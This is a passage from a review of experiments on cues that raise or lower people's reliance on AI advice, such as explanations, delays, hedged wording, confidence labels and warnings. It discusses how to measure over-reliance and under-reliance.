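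The first experiment tested supporting explanations, and the second tested counter-explanations. Both included laypeople with a well-calibrated AI, laypeople with an overconfident AI, and doctors with a well-calibrated AI. The ranges below give the smallest and largest changes across these three settings, measured against people with the same level of trust who got no explanation.

| | Supporting explanation at low trust | Counter-explanation at high trust |
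|---|---|---|
| Error it was meant to reduce | Under-reliance: down 13–31% | Over-reliance: down 10–23% |
| Both error rates added together | Down 9–38% | Down 19–36% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | Up 10–19% | Up 8–20% |

The supporting explanations reduced the error they targeted at least as much as the counter-explanations reduced theirs. If encouragement barely affected people who distrust an AI, the supporting explanations should have done much less. The ranges overlap, and Srinivasan and Thomason didn't test one direction against the other, so this isn't evidence that raising trust is easier.

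The combined error rate fell in all three settings for both kinds of explanation, so neither cue seems to have increased the opposite error enough to cancel its benefit.

A third experiment showed the same people supporting explanations when their trust in the AI was low and counter-explanations when it was high. It tested only the well-calibrated AI and was run once with laypeople and once with doctors. Both groups made fewer errors and better decisions overall with the combination than with either type of explanation alone. Apparently, the two cues don't undermine each other when the same person sees both at different times.

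#### A repeat with a real language model

These experiments used a simulated AI whose accuracy and confidence were set in advance. For the fifth experiment, Srinivasan and Thomason replaced it with LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model from 2024. The model answered each science question ten times, writing out its reasoning each time. Its most common answer became its advice, and the share of attempts that gave that answer became its stated confidence. One group of 30 laypeople got explanations based on their trust, and another group of 30 got no explanations.

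| When the user and the model disagreed | No explanations | Explanations based on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Accepted wrong advice at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct final decisions at low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Rejections of correct advice fell by about 21 percentage points and acceptances of wrong advice by 14. The cue meant to raise trust again worked at least as well as the cue meant to lower it.

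The explanations also seem to have helped people tell right advice from wrong. Across moments of low and high trust, people who got no explanations accepted right advice 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong advice. With explanations, the gap was 31.8 points. A change in how readily people accepted advice would be unlikely to widen the gap that much on its own.

The way the model produced counter-explanations may have helped. It took them from whichever of its ten attempts had reached the other answer, so it had none to show when all ten agreed. Users with high trust therefore saw reasons for doubt only when the attempts disagreed, which is when the model's advice is more likely to be wrong. That made the warnings partly targeted at wrong advice, unlike the counter-explanations that GPT-4o had written for every answer.

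#### Weaknesses in the comparison

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start of a session, but it doesn't guarantee that the low-trust people in each group remain comparable later. Suppose supporting explanations quickly raise trust above 4 among the people who are easiest to persuade. Their later decisions then no longer count as low-trust decisions, and the people still at low trust may differ from the low-trust people in the control group.

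Srinivasan and Thomason counted decisions rather than people, so a participant who stayed at low trust for 20 problems had much more influence on the low-trust result than one who stayed there for three. When they averaged each person's results first, the trends were similar. But most of those comparisons at low or high trust had fewer than 10 people per group, and fewer than five for the combined error rate.

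Asking for a trust rating after every problem could itself have made people think harder. A separate check suggests the ratings had little effect. Participants who gave them were right 61.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for those who didn't.

The results are limited evidence about algorithm aversion because none of the experiments singled out people who would reject a clearly superior system. Supporting explanations helped most when the AI was overconfident and users had seen it make confident mistakes. But that AI was right only 64% of the time, compared with 67% for laypeople working alone, so users who distrusted it weren't rejecting a better algorithm. The explanations still improved decisions, presumably because people accepted the AI's advice more selectively.

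### Slowing people down without giving reasons

An asymmetry did appear in the fourth experiment, in which Srinivasan and Thomason dropped the explanations and used only delays. Laypeople with low trust saw the message "AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before the AI's answer appeared. Those with high trust saw the answer immediately, along with a request to consider it carefully, and had to wait 10 seconds before making a final choice.

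The forced pause reduced errors and improved decisions when trust was high. The "AI is thinking" message made no clear difference when trust was low. Taken alone, these results look like good evidence that only cues meant to lower trust work.

However, only the forced pause gave people time to compare the AI's answer with their own. The "AI is thinking" message appeared before they had seen any answer, so they couldn't use that time to assess the advice. The message could only have helped by making the AI seem more careful, and the simulated AI wasn't doing any extra reasoning. If a system did reason for longer on harder questions and gave better answers as a result, users could learn something useful from a similar message.

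The supporting explanations came with a delay of their own. To encourage people to read them, Srinivasan and Thomason made participants wait 15 seconds after the advice appeared before they could choose. This leaves the following comparisons:

| User's trust | What the user got | New reasons | Time to consider the advice | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Supporting explanation | Yes | 15 seconds | Fewer |
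| Low | "AI is thinking" | No | None added | No clear change |
| High | Forced pause | No | 10 seconds | Fewer |

Nobody tested a forced pause after the advice when trust was low. If such a pause reduced under-reliance, some of the benefit now attributed to supporting explanations would be due to the wait. If it didn't, that would be much better evidence that distrustful people need reasons and not just time. The experiment covered only laypeople using a well-calibrated AI, and with about 30 people in each group, it could have missed a modest benefit from the "thinking" message.

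### Does the direction matter, or the content of the cue?

Experiments that used similar cues in both directions don't suggest that cues are generally better at lowering trust than raising it. In the middle periods of the pothole task, one sentence reduced over-trust and under-trust by similar proportions. A nearly identical message had a larger effect on under-trust in the piloting task, and explanations worked about equally well in both directions. The clearest difference between the directions came from two delays, but these also differed in timing and message. The content of a cue therefore seems to matter more than whether it raises or lowers trust.

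Cues that raise trust may still need to provide more information than cues that lower it. A brief pause may be enough for someone about to accept an AI's answer without thinking to notice that it conflicts with what they already know. But someone who has already decided to reject the answer may spend the pause going over the same doubts, and would need evidence that the answer is right.

The drone experiments complicate this explanation. "This choice might not be a good idea" gave people no new evidence about the drone, but people did less unnecessary steering by hand after a similar message in the piloting task. The message may have led them to look again at the permanent on-screen indicator, which showed high reliability in good weather. The drone messages also suggested that the user might have just made a poor choice, whereas "AI is thinking" gave users no reason to question their own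 behaviour.

A better test would vary only the direction of the correction. For instance, researchers could give people with low trust and people with high trust the same 10-second pause after the advice, with or without an explanation.

### Constant and selective cues

In Srinivasan and Thomason's first two experiments, one group got an explanation with every answer regardless of trust. This group did worse than people who got explanations only when their trust was low or high. Constant supporting explanations made doctors less accurate than no explanations. Among laypeople using the well-calibrated AI, these explanations increased under-reliance at low trust, which they were supposed to reduce.

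Showing a supporting explanation every time also gives it to people who already trust the AI. With the overconfident AI and in the doctors' task, constant explanations reduced errors when trust was low but not overall, which suggests that they encouraged over-reliance when trust was not low. People who see every explanation will also see convincing arguments for wrong answers more often. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that this eventually made participants distrust the explanations.

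Constant counter-explanations were less helpful than selective ones, and with the overconfident AI they left highly trusting users worse off than users who got none. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people stopped reading them closely. The control group in the drone experiment may also have stopped paying close attention to the reliability indicator, since they still delegated most inspections in the first storm after good weather.

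Constant information isn't always harmful, as one experiment shows. In *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, Fukuchi and Yamada (2023) asked people to work through 60 CAPTCHAs, the images of warped letters and numbers that websites use to keep out bots. For each image, people either typed the characters or handed the task to an AI. The images came in four styles. The AI had learned two of them, getting 90% of the images right in one and 60% in the other, but it failed on every image in the remaining two. The cue was the AI's confidence in its answer, so it could raise or lower reliance depending on the image.

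Fukuchi and Yamada trained a program to predict whether a person would leave the next image to the AI if shown the AI's confidence figure, and if not. The program then showed the figure if doing so was likely to bring the person's chance of delegating closer to the AI's chance of success. In one session, it showed a confidence of 0.89 on the first image and nothing on the next three, which the person correctly left to the AI. When an image came up in a style the AI couldn't read, the program showed 0.09 and the person took over.

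When the software showed confidence figures at random, people made worse delegation decisions as the figures became rarer. When it used its predictions to choose when to show them, people's decisions did not get worse with fewer figures. Being selective helped by sparing people unnecessary messages, and constant figures did not mislead them. Fukuchi and Yamada took the random group from an earlier round of data collection, so other differences between the groups could have affected the result.

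Constant cues may have done more harm in one study than the other because the two studies showed different types of information. A confidence figure rises and falls with the AI's chance of being right, so people can use it to tell good answers from bad ones even when they see it every time. The supporting explanations gave reasons for the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. For someone already inclined to accept that answer, another reason to do so was more likely to lower their threshold for relying on the AI than to help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

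## Choosing a cue that lowers reliance

When people rely on a system too much, a designer can warn them before they start, put a notice beside every answer, or step in only when a particular answer or choice looks doubtful. Any designer can add a general notice that an assistant makes mistakes, but more selective cues require more information. A warning about one answer helps only if the software can detect that the answer is likely to be wrong.

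De Visser and colleagues listed six ways for a robot or AI system to dampen trust. The navigation app examples here are invented.

| Method | Example | Earlier research cited? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower expectations | "Directions may be less reliable in this snow." | No |
| Express reduced confidence | "Low confidence in this route." | No |
| Add caveats | "This app can't plan routes for lorries." | No |
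| Explain limitations | "Covers public roads only. Traffic data can be ten minutes old." | No |
| Ask for help | "Is the road ahead open?" | Yes |
| Give timely warnings | "Satellite signal fading. Be ready to find the next turning yourself." | Yes |

In 2020, most of the methods on the list were still proposals. Experiments have since tested methods similar to several of them. Confidence labels and hedged answers are versions of the second method, descriptions of where a system fails are a version of the fourth, and the messages in Okamura and Yamada's drone experiments are timely warnings.

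De Visser and colleagues recommend dampening after a machine has made a lucky guess, or a mistake that nobody noticed, because trust can then stay high for no good reason. They also considered a robot that lowers expectations and then performs well. One needless warning may do little harm and could make the operator more attentive, but a robot that repeatedly lowers expectations may gradually lose trust that it deserves.

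### Changing expectations before use

People often expect a lot of a new machine, so the start seems a natural time to lower their expectations. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) tried this with a writing assistant in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*. They asked 149 people in India and the United States to write two short pieces, such as a description of a favourite food or a request for leave from work, while GPT-4o suggested the next few words. Before writing, some participants saw bar charts of the AI's supposed values, including how important it rated family, work and religion. Gao and colleagues made the charts from GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs.

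Reliance here means the share of the finished text that came from the AI. It was 36% for people who saw no charts and 24% for people who saw the charts before doing anything else. Reliance fell in both countries, from 51% to 36% among Indian participants and from 22% to 11% among Americans. Two other groups answered the values questions before seeing the charts, and people in one of these groups saw their own answers next to the AI's. Neither group relied on the AI significantly less than the comparison group.

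That pattern makes the result hard to interpret. The comparison group answered the values questions before writing and saw no charts, while the only group with a significant drop saw the charts without answering the questions, so either difference could explain the drop. The fairest comparison is with the people who answered the questions and then saw the same charts, and their drop wasn't significant. The analysis also seems to treat each person's two pieces as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

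Most of the AI's suggestions were unrelated to the values in the charts, so people who used fewer suggestions were mostly rejecting text that the charts gave them no particular reason to doubt. This wasn't a problem for Gao and colleagues, because they wanted people to write more in their own words, and essays in the first group did become less alike. In a task with right and wrong answers, the same general drop in reliance could do harm. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) surveyed attempts to calibrate trust in automated systems and found that the choice of measure often limits what researchers can conclude about a cue. The measure used here can't distinguish a drop in over-reliance from a general drop in reliance.

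### General warnings

The most familiar cue for lowering reliance is probably the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested it on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student diagnosed three cases written to have two plausible diagnoses. After choosing one, the student read feedback attributed to ChatGPT in favor of the other and could switch. Students switched 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it.

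The title slightly overstates the result. These students hardly took the AI's advice, giving it about half the weight that people typically gave advice in earlier experiments. As Kıyak and colleagues point out, this left little reliance for a warning to remove. The estimate is also imprecise, since the data are compatible with the notice halving the odds of a switch or more than doubling them. Because both diagnoses were plausible in every case, nobody can say whether a student who switched was relying on the AI too much.

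The trial is decent evidence that the notice does little for people who already discount the AI, but much weaker evidence about people who paste in whatever the chatbot produces. The notice may have made students think. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned group explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of the others, though this difference wasn't quite significant (p = 0.059).

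*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people deal with plausible but false AI answers, offers a reason why general warnings might fail more widely. It distinguishes between suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and letting it affect a decision. Someone can suspect an answer without checking it, or check it and miss the error. A general warning can raise suspicion, but it leaves the checking and the decision to the user.

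An experiment by Spearing and colleagues on AI-generated misinformation fits this account. Blanchard and colleagues report that warnings about the source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of the specific false claims they read. That is close to the worst outcome for a cue meant to lower reliance, because people could start to doubt accurate material while the false claims still influence them.

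General warnings had the weakest and most mixed results of the cues in the review. A company might keep a general warning for legal reasons, but its protection appears limited. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

### Warnings about where the system fails

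A designer who knows which kinds of questions a system gets wrong can warn people only about those. Developers often know about such failures but can't simply fix them, because retraining a model to remove one failure may introduce others.

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, recruited 225 people for three tasks. Within each task, some worked alone, some saw a simulated AI's answers, and some also saw a description whenever an item was of a kind the AI often got wrong, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". Everyone who saw the AI's answers was told it was 90% accurate. It was in fact right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only two of five items of one flagged kind and one of five of another.

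| Task | AI right on 2 of 5 | AI right on 1 of 5 | Did descriptions help people correct the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Very short reviews | Reviews with many exclamation marks | Neither kind |
| Labelling satellite images | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses | Neither kind |
| Identifying birds | Two species of wren | Two species of woodpecker | Woodpeckers only |

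The descriptions helped with one of the six kinds of item, the woodpeckers. People could tell the two species apart when they worked alone, but they did worse when they saw the AI's answers, and the description brought their accuracy back up. A targeted warning can work only where people are able to do the task themselves and the AI's answers make them do worse. In the satellite task, people were already about 90% accurate alone and caught the AI's mistakes without help, so a warning had nothing to add.

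The hotel review results are odder, because participants in every group averaged fewer correct answers than the 22 out of 30 they would have got by always following the AI. Each review was either genuine or fake, so where the AI was right only 20% of the time, choosing the opposite answer would be right 80% of the time. Someone who did this on flagged reviews and followed the AI on the rest would have got 26 right. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people didn't know what to do once they learned the AI was probably wrong, which suggests that a warning should include the next step ("for reviews like this, the opposite answer is usually right").

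People given descriptions improved over the course of both the review and bird tasks. A 30-item experiment may therefore understate how much such warnings can help someone who uses a system every day.

These warnings don't seem to have made people rely less on the AI's good answers. On ordinary items, people who saw descriptions tended to rely on the AI slightly more than people who saw only its answers, though the paper reports no significant difference. If the tendency is real, it counts against the claim that cues meant to lower reliance also reduce reliance on good advice. People who know that an AI's errors fall into a few categories may see it as more dependable everywhere else. Trust ratings didn't change.

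Overall accuracy was higher with the AI and descriptions than with no AI in two of the three tasks, but it was never significantly higher than with the AI alone. Blanchard and colleagues cite the experiment as showing better error-checking across all three tasks, which overstates its results. They call targeted warnings promising but say the evidence is still limited.

Describing every weakness would probably be ineffective, since people start to ignore messages that appear constantly. Cabrera and colleagues recommend short descriptions that cover only common or serious failures.

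### Warning people as they make a choice

Some systems fail under certain conditions rather than on certain kinds of question. In the first of Okamura and Yamada's 2020 drone experiments, the automatic pothole inspection became unreliable in a storm, and the software showed a cue to people who kept choosing the automatic inspection. Each of four groups got a different cue. Okamura and Yamada included the 116 people who inspected enough of the road.

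| Cue | People | By hand, good weather | By hand, storm | Correct inspections, storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 19 | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Red warning sign | 18 | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| "This choice might not be a good idea" | 29 | 17% | 63% | 72% |

The sentence cue had by far the largest effect. Only its group did significantly more manual inspections in the storm than the group with no cue, and it also significantly outperformed the cartoon eyes. Between the tenth and fifteenth checkpoints, the share of people delegating persistently enough to trigger the cue fell from 45% to 7% in the sentence group, but rose from 47% to 63% in the cartoon-eyes group.

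Okamura and Yamada attribute this to the fact that only the sentence mentioned the user's choice. A red triangle or a falling tone signals that something is wrong, but the user still has to work out what it is and what to do about it. "This choice might not be a good idea" refers to the button the user has just pressed, and because there was only one other button, the alternative was clear. By contrast, the people judging hotel reviews had precise figures on the AI's accuracy but no hint about what to do with them.

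The experiment doesn't prove this explanation, because the sentence was also the only cue that used words. A message such as "Reliability is low", which leaves out the choice, would have been a useful comparison. The tone may have been less effective because it played over thunder and drone noise.

Correct inspections rose from 60% to 72%, about what one would expect from moving 41 of every 100 inspections from a drone that was right half the time to people who were right about 86% of the time. The groups' accuracy didn't differ significantly, but discrimination ($d'$) by person and drone together was significantly higher with the sentence than without a cue. The sample also excludes 78 of the 194 people who started, because they strayed from the route and ran out of time. If the five groups began at similar sizes, some lost about half their members and others only about a quarter, so the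 remaining groups may not have been fully comparable.

A reliability gauge was on screen throughout, but people who got no cue barely changed their behavior when its reading dropped. Earlier studies had found that continuously displaying a system's confidence helped people calibrate their trust. Okamura and Yamada suggest that their participants noticed the gauge but didn't work out what it meant for them, and might have done so with more time. Because every group had the gauge, the experiment can't show that it was useless. It may even have made the sentence more effective by giving people something to check once they had a reason to.

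### Hedged wording

A chatbot doesn't need a separate warning, because it can express doubt in its answers. The wording greatly affects how much people rely on them, at least when people can easily look for the answer elsewhere. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people working on trivia questions could accept a language model's answer or look it up themselves. The figures show how often they relied on answers that began with each phrase.

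| Opening of the answer | Relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

A designer could easily misjudge some of these phrases. "Pretty sure" and "pretty confident" seem almost interchangeable, but one got 52% and the other 84%. The weakest phrases almost eliminated reliance, with nearly every version of "not sure, maybe" falling between 0% and 8%. If a model hedges like this on a correct answer, almost nobody will use it. The reported figures all differ by multiples of four percentage points, which would fit about 25 judgements per phrase, so the smaller gaps may not mean much.

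Hedging had a much milder effect in *I'm Not Sure, But*, a medical search experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024). They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no health questions that most laypeople couldn't answer from memory. Participants could use any resources they liked, and most also saw an answer from an AI search engine, with links. The AI was right on four of the eight questions. For one group, half of the AI's answers opened with a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but it seems"), and for another, half opened with an impersonal one ("It's not clear, but it seems").

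| Group | Agreed with plain answers | Agreed with hedged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers only | 81% | n/a |
| First-person hedges | 80% | 73% |
| Impersonal hedges | 85% | 71% |

People who never saw the AI's answers gave the same answer as the AI 58% of the time, so agreement of 71% or 73% means the hedges removed perhaps a third to a half of the AI's influence.

The first-person hedges got most of the attention because only the group that saw them agreed with the AI significantly less over the whole session than people who saw plain answers. But the gap in agreement between plain and hedged answers was larger with impersonal hedges, and was statistically significant only there. People in that group seem to have moved their trust from hedged answers to plain ones. If so, "I'm not sure" may be better for making people more careful in general, and "it's not clear" for steering them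 away from particular answers. The differences are small, so designers should test this before relying on it.

First-person hedges also made people's final answers more accurate, even though Kim and colleagues assigned the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than plain ones. The hedges probably helped because half of the AI's answers were wrong and people could look things up, so almost anything that made them rely less on the AI had a good chance of helping. With a system that is right 95% of the time, randomly placed hedges would mostly steer people away from correct answers.

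### Confidence labels

Whether a label or hedge improves decisions depends on how well it matches the system's accuracy. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles. After answering each one, participants saw a simulated AI's answer with a statement that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could then change their own answer. The AI got half the puzzles right, while unaided people in a pilot study got about a quarter right.

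The label was helpful on eight puzzles, where it showed high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. It was misleading on seven puzzles and moderate on the other five. After people saw the AI's answer, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles with helpful labels and by 2 points on puzzles with misleading ones.

Fregosi and colleagues also calculated the ratio of how often people made each kind of mistake to how often they avoided it. A ratio above 1 means people made the mistake more often than they avoided it.

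| Mistake | High confidence | Moderate | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a right answer for the AI's wrong one | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Rejecting the AI's right answer and staying wrong | 0.53 | 1.44 | 5.96 |

The low-confidence label made people rely less on bad advice, as a lowering cue should. It also made them reject good advice several times as often as they accepted it. People had little way to tell from the label whether it was justified, so it made them more reluctant to accept the AI's answer either way. The label raises people's threshold for accepting each answer it appears on, but they become better at discriminating between good and bad advice only if the software labels the answers that warrant it.

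This is some of the clearest evidence that a cue meant to lower reliance can also make people rely less on good advice. But part of the contrast could come from the puzzles, because each combination of label and answer appeared on its own set, in the same order for everyone, and some sets may have been harder. Every AI answer also came with a label, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without labels.

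Before displaying confidence scores, a designer should check that they are higher on right answers than on wrong ones, as well as accurate on average. If a system is right 70% of the time and shows "70% confident" on every answer, the score is accurate but doesn't help people decide which answers to reject. With language models, the tone of the text can be a separate problem, because it may not match the model's internal confidence. Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which matching a model's explanations to its internal confidence narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy.

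Designers can also lower reliance by showing people reasons against an answer or by forcing them to pause, both of which worked in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments. Highlighting doubtful passages and making people commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's can lower it too.

### When over-trust persists

Trust is not always easy to lower. The best-known example is *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016), in which a robot first guided each participant to a room, performing badly for half of them. Minutes later, smoke filled the building and a fire alarm sounded. All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had just watched it fail. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in.

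The main experiment didn't directly test a lowering cue, because nobody got a message telling them to doubt the robot. But watching a robot get lost should be at least as persuasive as reading that it might. The emergency may have influenced people more than their trust in the robot did. People in smoke have little time to think and may assume that an emergency robot has information they don't, so a warning they read earlier, in calm conditions, may have very little effect.

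Training doesn't remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases with the option of consulting ChatGPT, and about 70% used it. Those randomly assigned to a version with deliberate, clinically significant errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who got error-free suggestions. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course made them less vulnerable to the errors.

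People who saw the most effective drone message still delegated 37% of inspections in the storm to a system no better than a coin toss. In Okamura and Yamada's second experiment, the same message made no difference during a storm at the start, when participants had just read that the drone was accurate. If a failure is serious and predictable, a designer may do better to switch off the automatic option or make manual control the default than to rely on a warning.

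## Telling when a warning has overshot into disuse

A warning that lowers reliance on AI has overshot if users lose more by rejecting correct advice than they gain by rejecting incorrect advice. To detect this, a designer has to check whether users accept less correct advice as well as less incorrect advice, and whether the loss outweighs the gain.

### Counting both errors

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how misleading a single rate can be, using a change that raised reliance. The AI was right on 75 of every 100 decisions. Some people saw only its overall advice, while others also saw explanations and separate advice for each type of input.

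| Out of 100 decisions | Overall advice only | Fuller advice |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice (of 75) | 50.8 | 58.0 |
| Accepted wrong advice (of 25) | 14.1 | 16.1 |
| Right to accept or reject | 61.8 | 66.9 |

People given the fuller advice followed the AI more often, which improved their results because the AI was usually right, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A warning that moved people from the right-hand column to the left would prevent two cases of over-reliance in every 100 decisions, but it would also lead people to reject about seven more right answers. A designer who counted only cases of over-reliance would call that warning a success.

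Some researchers defend focusing on over-reliance. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) gives the example of a community health worker who uses a chatbot. If she follows a wrong answer, she may give a patient the wrong dose, whereas if she rejects a right one, she falls back on her training, supervisors and colleagues, and is at worst no better off than she would be without the chatbot.

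This is a good reason to give over-reliance more weight, but not to leave out under-reliance. A worker who ignores the chatbot does whatever she would have done without it. If she was about to give the wrong dose and the chatbot had the right one, the patient still gets the wrong dose.

Public records also miss disuse. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, searched 1,339 reported AI incidents for signs of over-reliance and found that the yearly number had grown. Few people would think to report a case where somebody ignored a correct answer.

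### A disclaimer, highlighting and a withheld answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both errors for three lowering cues. They gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the American law-school admission test and two photographs of jars, one of chickpeas and one of jellybeans, whose contents people had to estimate. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. On the logic questions, the advice was right half the time. A control group saw the advice as GPT-4o wrote it, and each of the other groups saw one of these changes:

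- **Disclaimer:** every answer ended with a reminder to "verify this information" and a statement that the AI might not know the full context.
- **Uncertainty highlighting:** red or pink marked words to which the model had given a low probability.
- **Withheld answer:** the AI gave its reasoning but left out the conclusion, so people had to work it out.

Bo and colleagues looked only at cases in which the person's first answer differed from the advice. They used three measures:

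$$\text{reliance on good advice} = \frac{\text{good advice accepted}}{\text{all good advice}}$$

$$\text{self-reliance} = \frac{\text{bad advice rejected}}{\text{all bad advice}}$$

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{reliance on good advice}}{1 - \text{self-reliance}}$$

The denominator of the last fraction is the share of bad advice that people accepted, so a ratio of 1 means they followed good and bad advice equally often.

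These were the results on the logic questions. The last two columns convert the same rates into discrimination ($d'$) and the reliance threshold ($c$), where a higher $c$ means more reluctance to accept advice.

| Logic questions | Reliance on good advice | Self-reliance | Ratio | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.17 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Disclaimer | 0.71 | 0.56 | 1.62 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
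| Highlighting | 0.52 | 0.62 | 1.35 | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| Withheld answer | 0.58 | 0.63 | 1.54 | 0.5 | +0.1 |

Highlighting led people to reject significantly more bad advice, but their reliance on good advice also fell, from 0.66 to 0.52, which is the pattern a designer should worry about. The fall wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.1) and could be due to chance. But each rate comes from fewer than about 100 decisions, which is too few to rule out a serious loss.

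Rejecting bad advice also helped less than you would expect from the self-reliance figures. People's first answers were right only 36% of the time, so many who rejected a wrong answer kept a wrong one of their own. Highlighting led people to reject 18 more of every 100 pieces of bad advice, which might have protected six or seven right answers. It also led them to reject 14 more of every 100 pieces of good advice, and each of those rejections left a wrong answer in place. On these rough figures, highlighting lost more right answers than it protected, even with an AI that was wrong half the time. None of the cues significantly changed final accuracy.

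The disclaimer did better. People who saw it rejected more bad advice and accepted slightly more good advice. This is some evidence, though not strong, against the claim that cues meant to lower trust always make people accept less good advice too. Neither improvement was clearly significant (p = 0.05 and p = 0.2). The ratio was significant (p = 0.04), but Bo and colleagues made 36 comparisons of this kind across the two tasks, and one or two would probably fall below 0.05 by chance. Kıyak and colleagues later detected no effect from a similar notice.

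#### Why the ratio can hide an overshoot

A higher ratio doesn't always mean better decisions. In the first section's invented example, moving from the lenient to the strict threshold raises the ratio from 1.5 to 2.3, but also the number of mistakes from 20 to 30. The ratio tends to rise whenever people become more reluctant to accept advice, because a stricter threshold reduces their acceptance of bad advice by a larger proportion than their acceptance of good advice. A designer should look at the two rates themselves, or at $d'$.

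This happened with the jars. An estimate can move part of the way towards the advice, so Bo and colleagues calculated how far each person moved:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

A person who keeps their first estimate scores 0, and one who adopts the AI's number scores 1. Bo and colleagues then repeated the analysis with three definitions of reliance. Advice counted as good if it was closer to the true number than the person's own estimate. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the control group.

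| What counted as reliance | Control | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Withheld answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Any move towards the advice** | | | | |
| Reliance on good advice | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.67* |
| Self-reliance | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.43* |
| **More than halfway** | | | | |
| Reliance on good advice | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Self-reliance | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.55* |
| **Almost all the way** | | | | |
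| Reliance on good advice | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.30* | 0.34 |
| Self-reliance | 0.68 | 0.79* | 0.77 | 0.67 |

If any movement counts as reliance, withholding the answer reduced the acceptance of bad advice from 85% to 57%, and of good advice from 91% to 67%. People distinguished good advice from bad about equally well with or without the answer ($d'$ was 0.3 in both groups), but the ratio of good-advice to bad-advice acceptance rose slightly, from 1.07 to 1.18. Distrust may not be the main reason people used less advice, since they now had to do the sums themselves to get a number from it.

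With highlighting, by contrast, people still moved towards the advice about as often, but fewer adopted it almost completely. That isn't necessarily a mistake in an estimation task, because the average of two guesses is often more accurate than either one. The disclaimer slightly increased people's use of good advice on the logic questions, but that gain didn't appear in the estimation task under any definition.

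#### Confidence and user ratings

A user who has wrongly rejected good advice may feel no doubt about it. Bo and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence from 1 to 5 before and after the advice. On the logic questions, confidence rose more when people wrongly followed or rejected the AI's advice than when they made the right choice. Among the individual groups, this difference was significant only for highlighting, the cue meant to show people where to be unsure.

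The disclaimer again did somewhat better. Among people who took the AI's advice on a logic question, those who saw the disclaimer gained less confidence when the advice was wrong. With the jars, only the withheld answer led to larger gains in confidence after right decisions than after wrong ones.

At the end, participants rated the advice. All three cues made it seem less helpful, and highlighting also made it seem less accurate and left people feeling less confident. People who often used chatbots gave higher ratings but didn't rely on the advice any more than others did. Low ratings alone therefore can't show that a cue has overshot.

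Extra time isn't a reliable sign of better judgement either. People spent longer on the advice with highlighting, and longest when the answer was withheld. The disclaimer added little time but gave the best result on the logic questions.

### Lessons about AI

Teaching people how chatbots work and fail may be no safer than warning them. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, found that it did not help students judge ChatGPT's answers in a small experiment with 36 Estonians in their last year of school. Nineteen spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it well. The other 17 read a short general introduction. All of them then solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong.

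| | Short introduction | Lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong suggestions | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected right suggestions | 19.1% | 36.8% |

The drop in over-reliance could easily be chance (p = 0.24), but the rise in under-reliance was statistically significant (p = 0.025). If both figures are accurate, the lesson made students not only less willing to accept suggestions but also worse at telling right ones from wrong ones.

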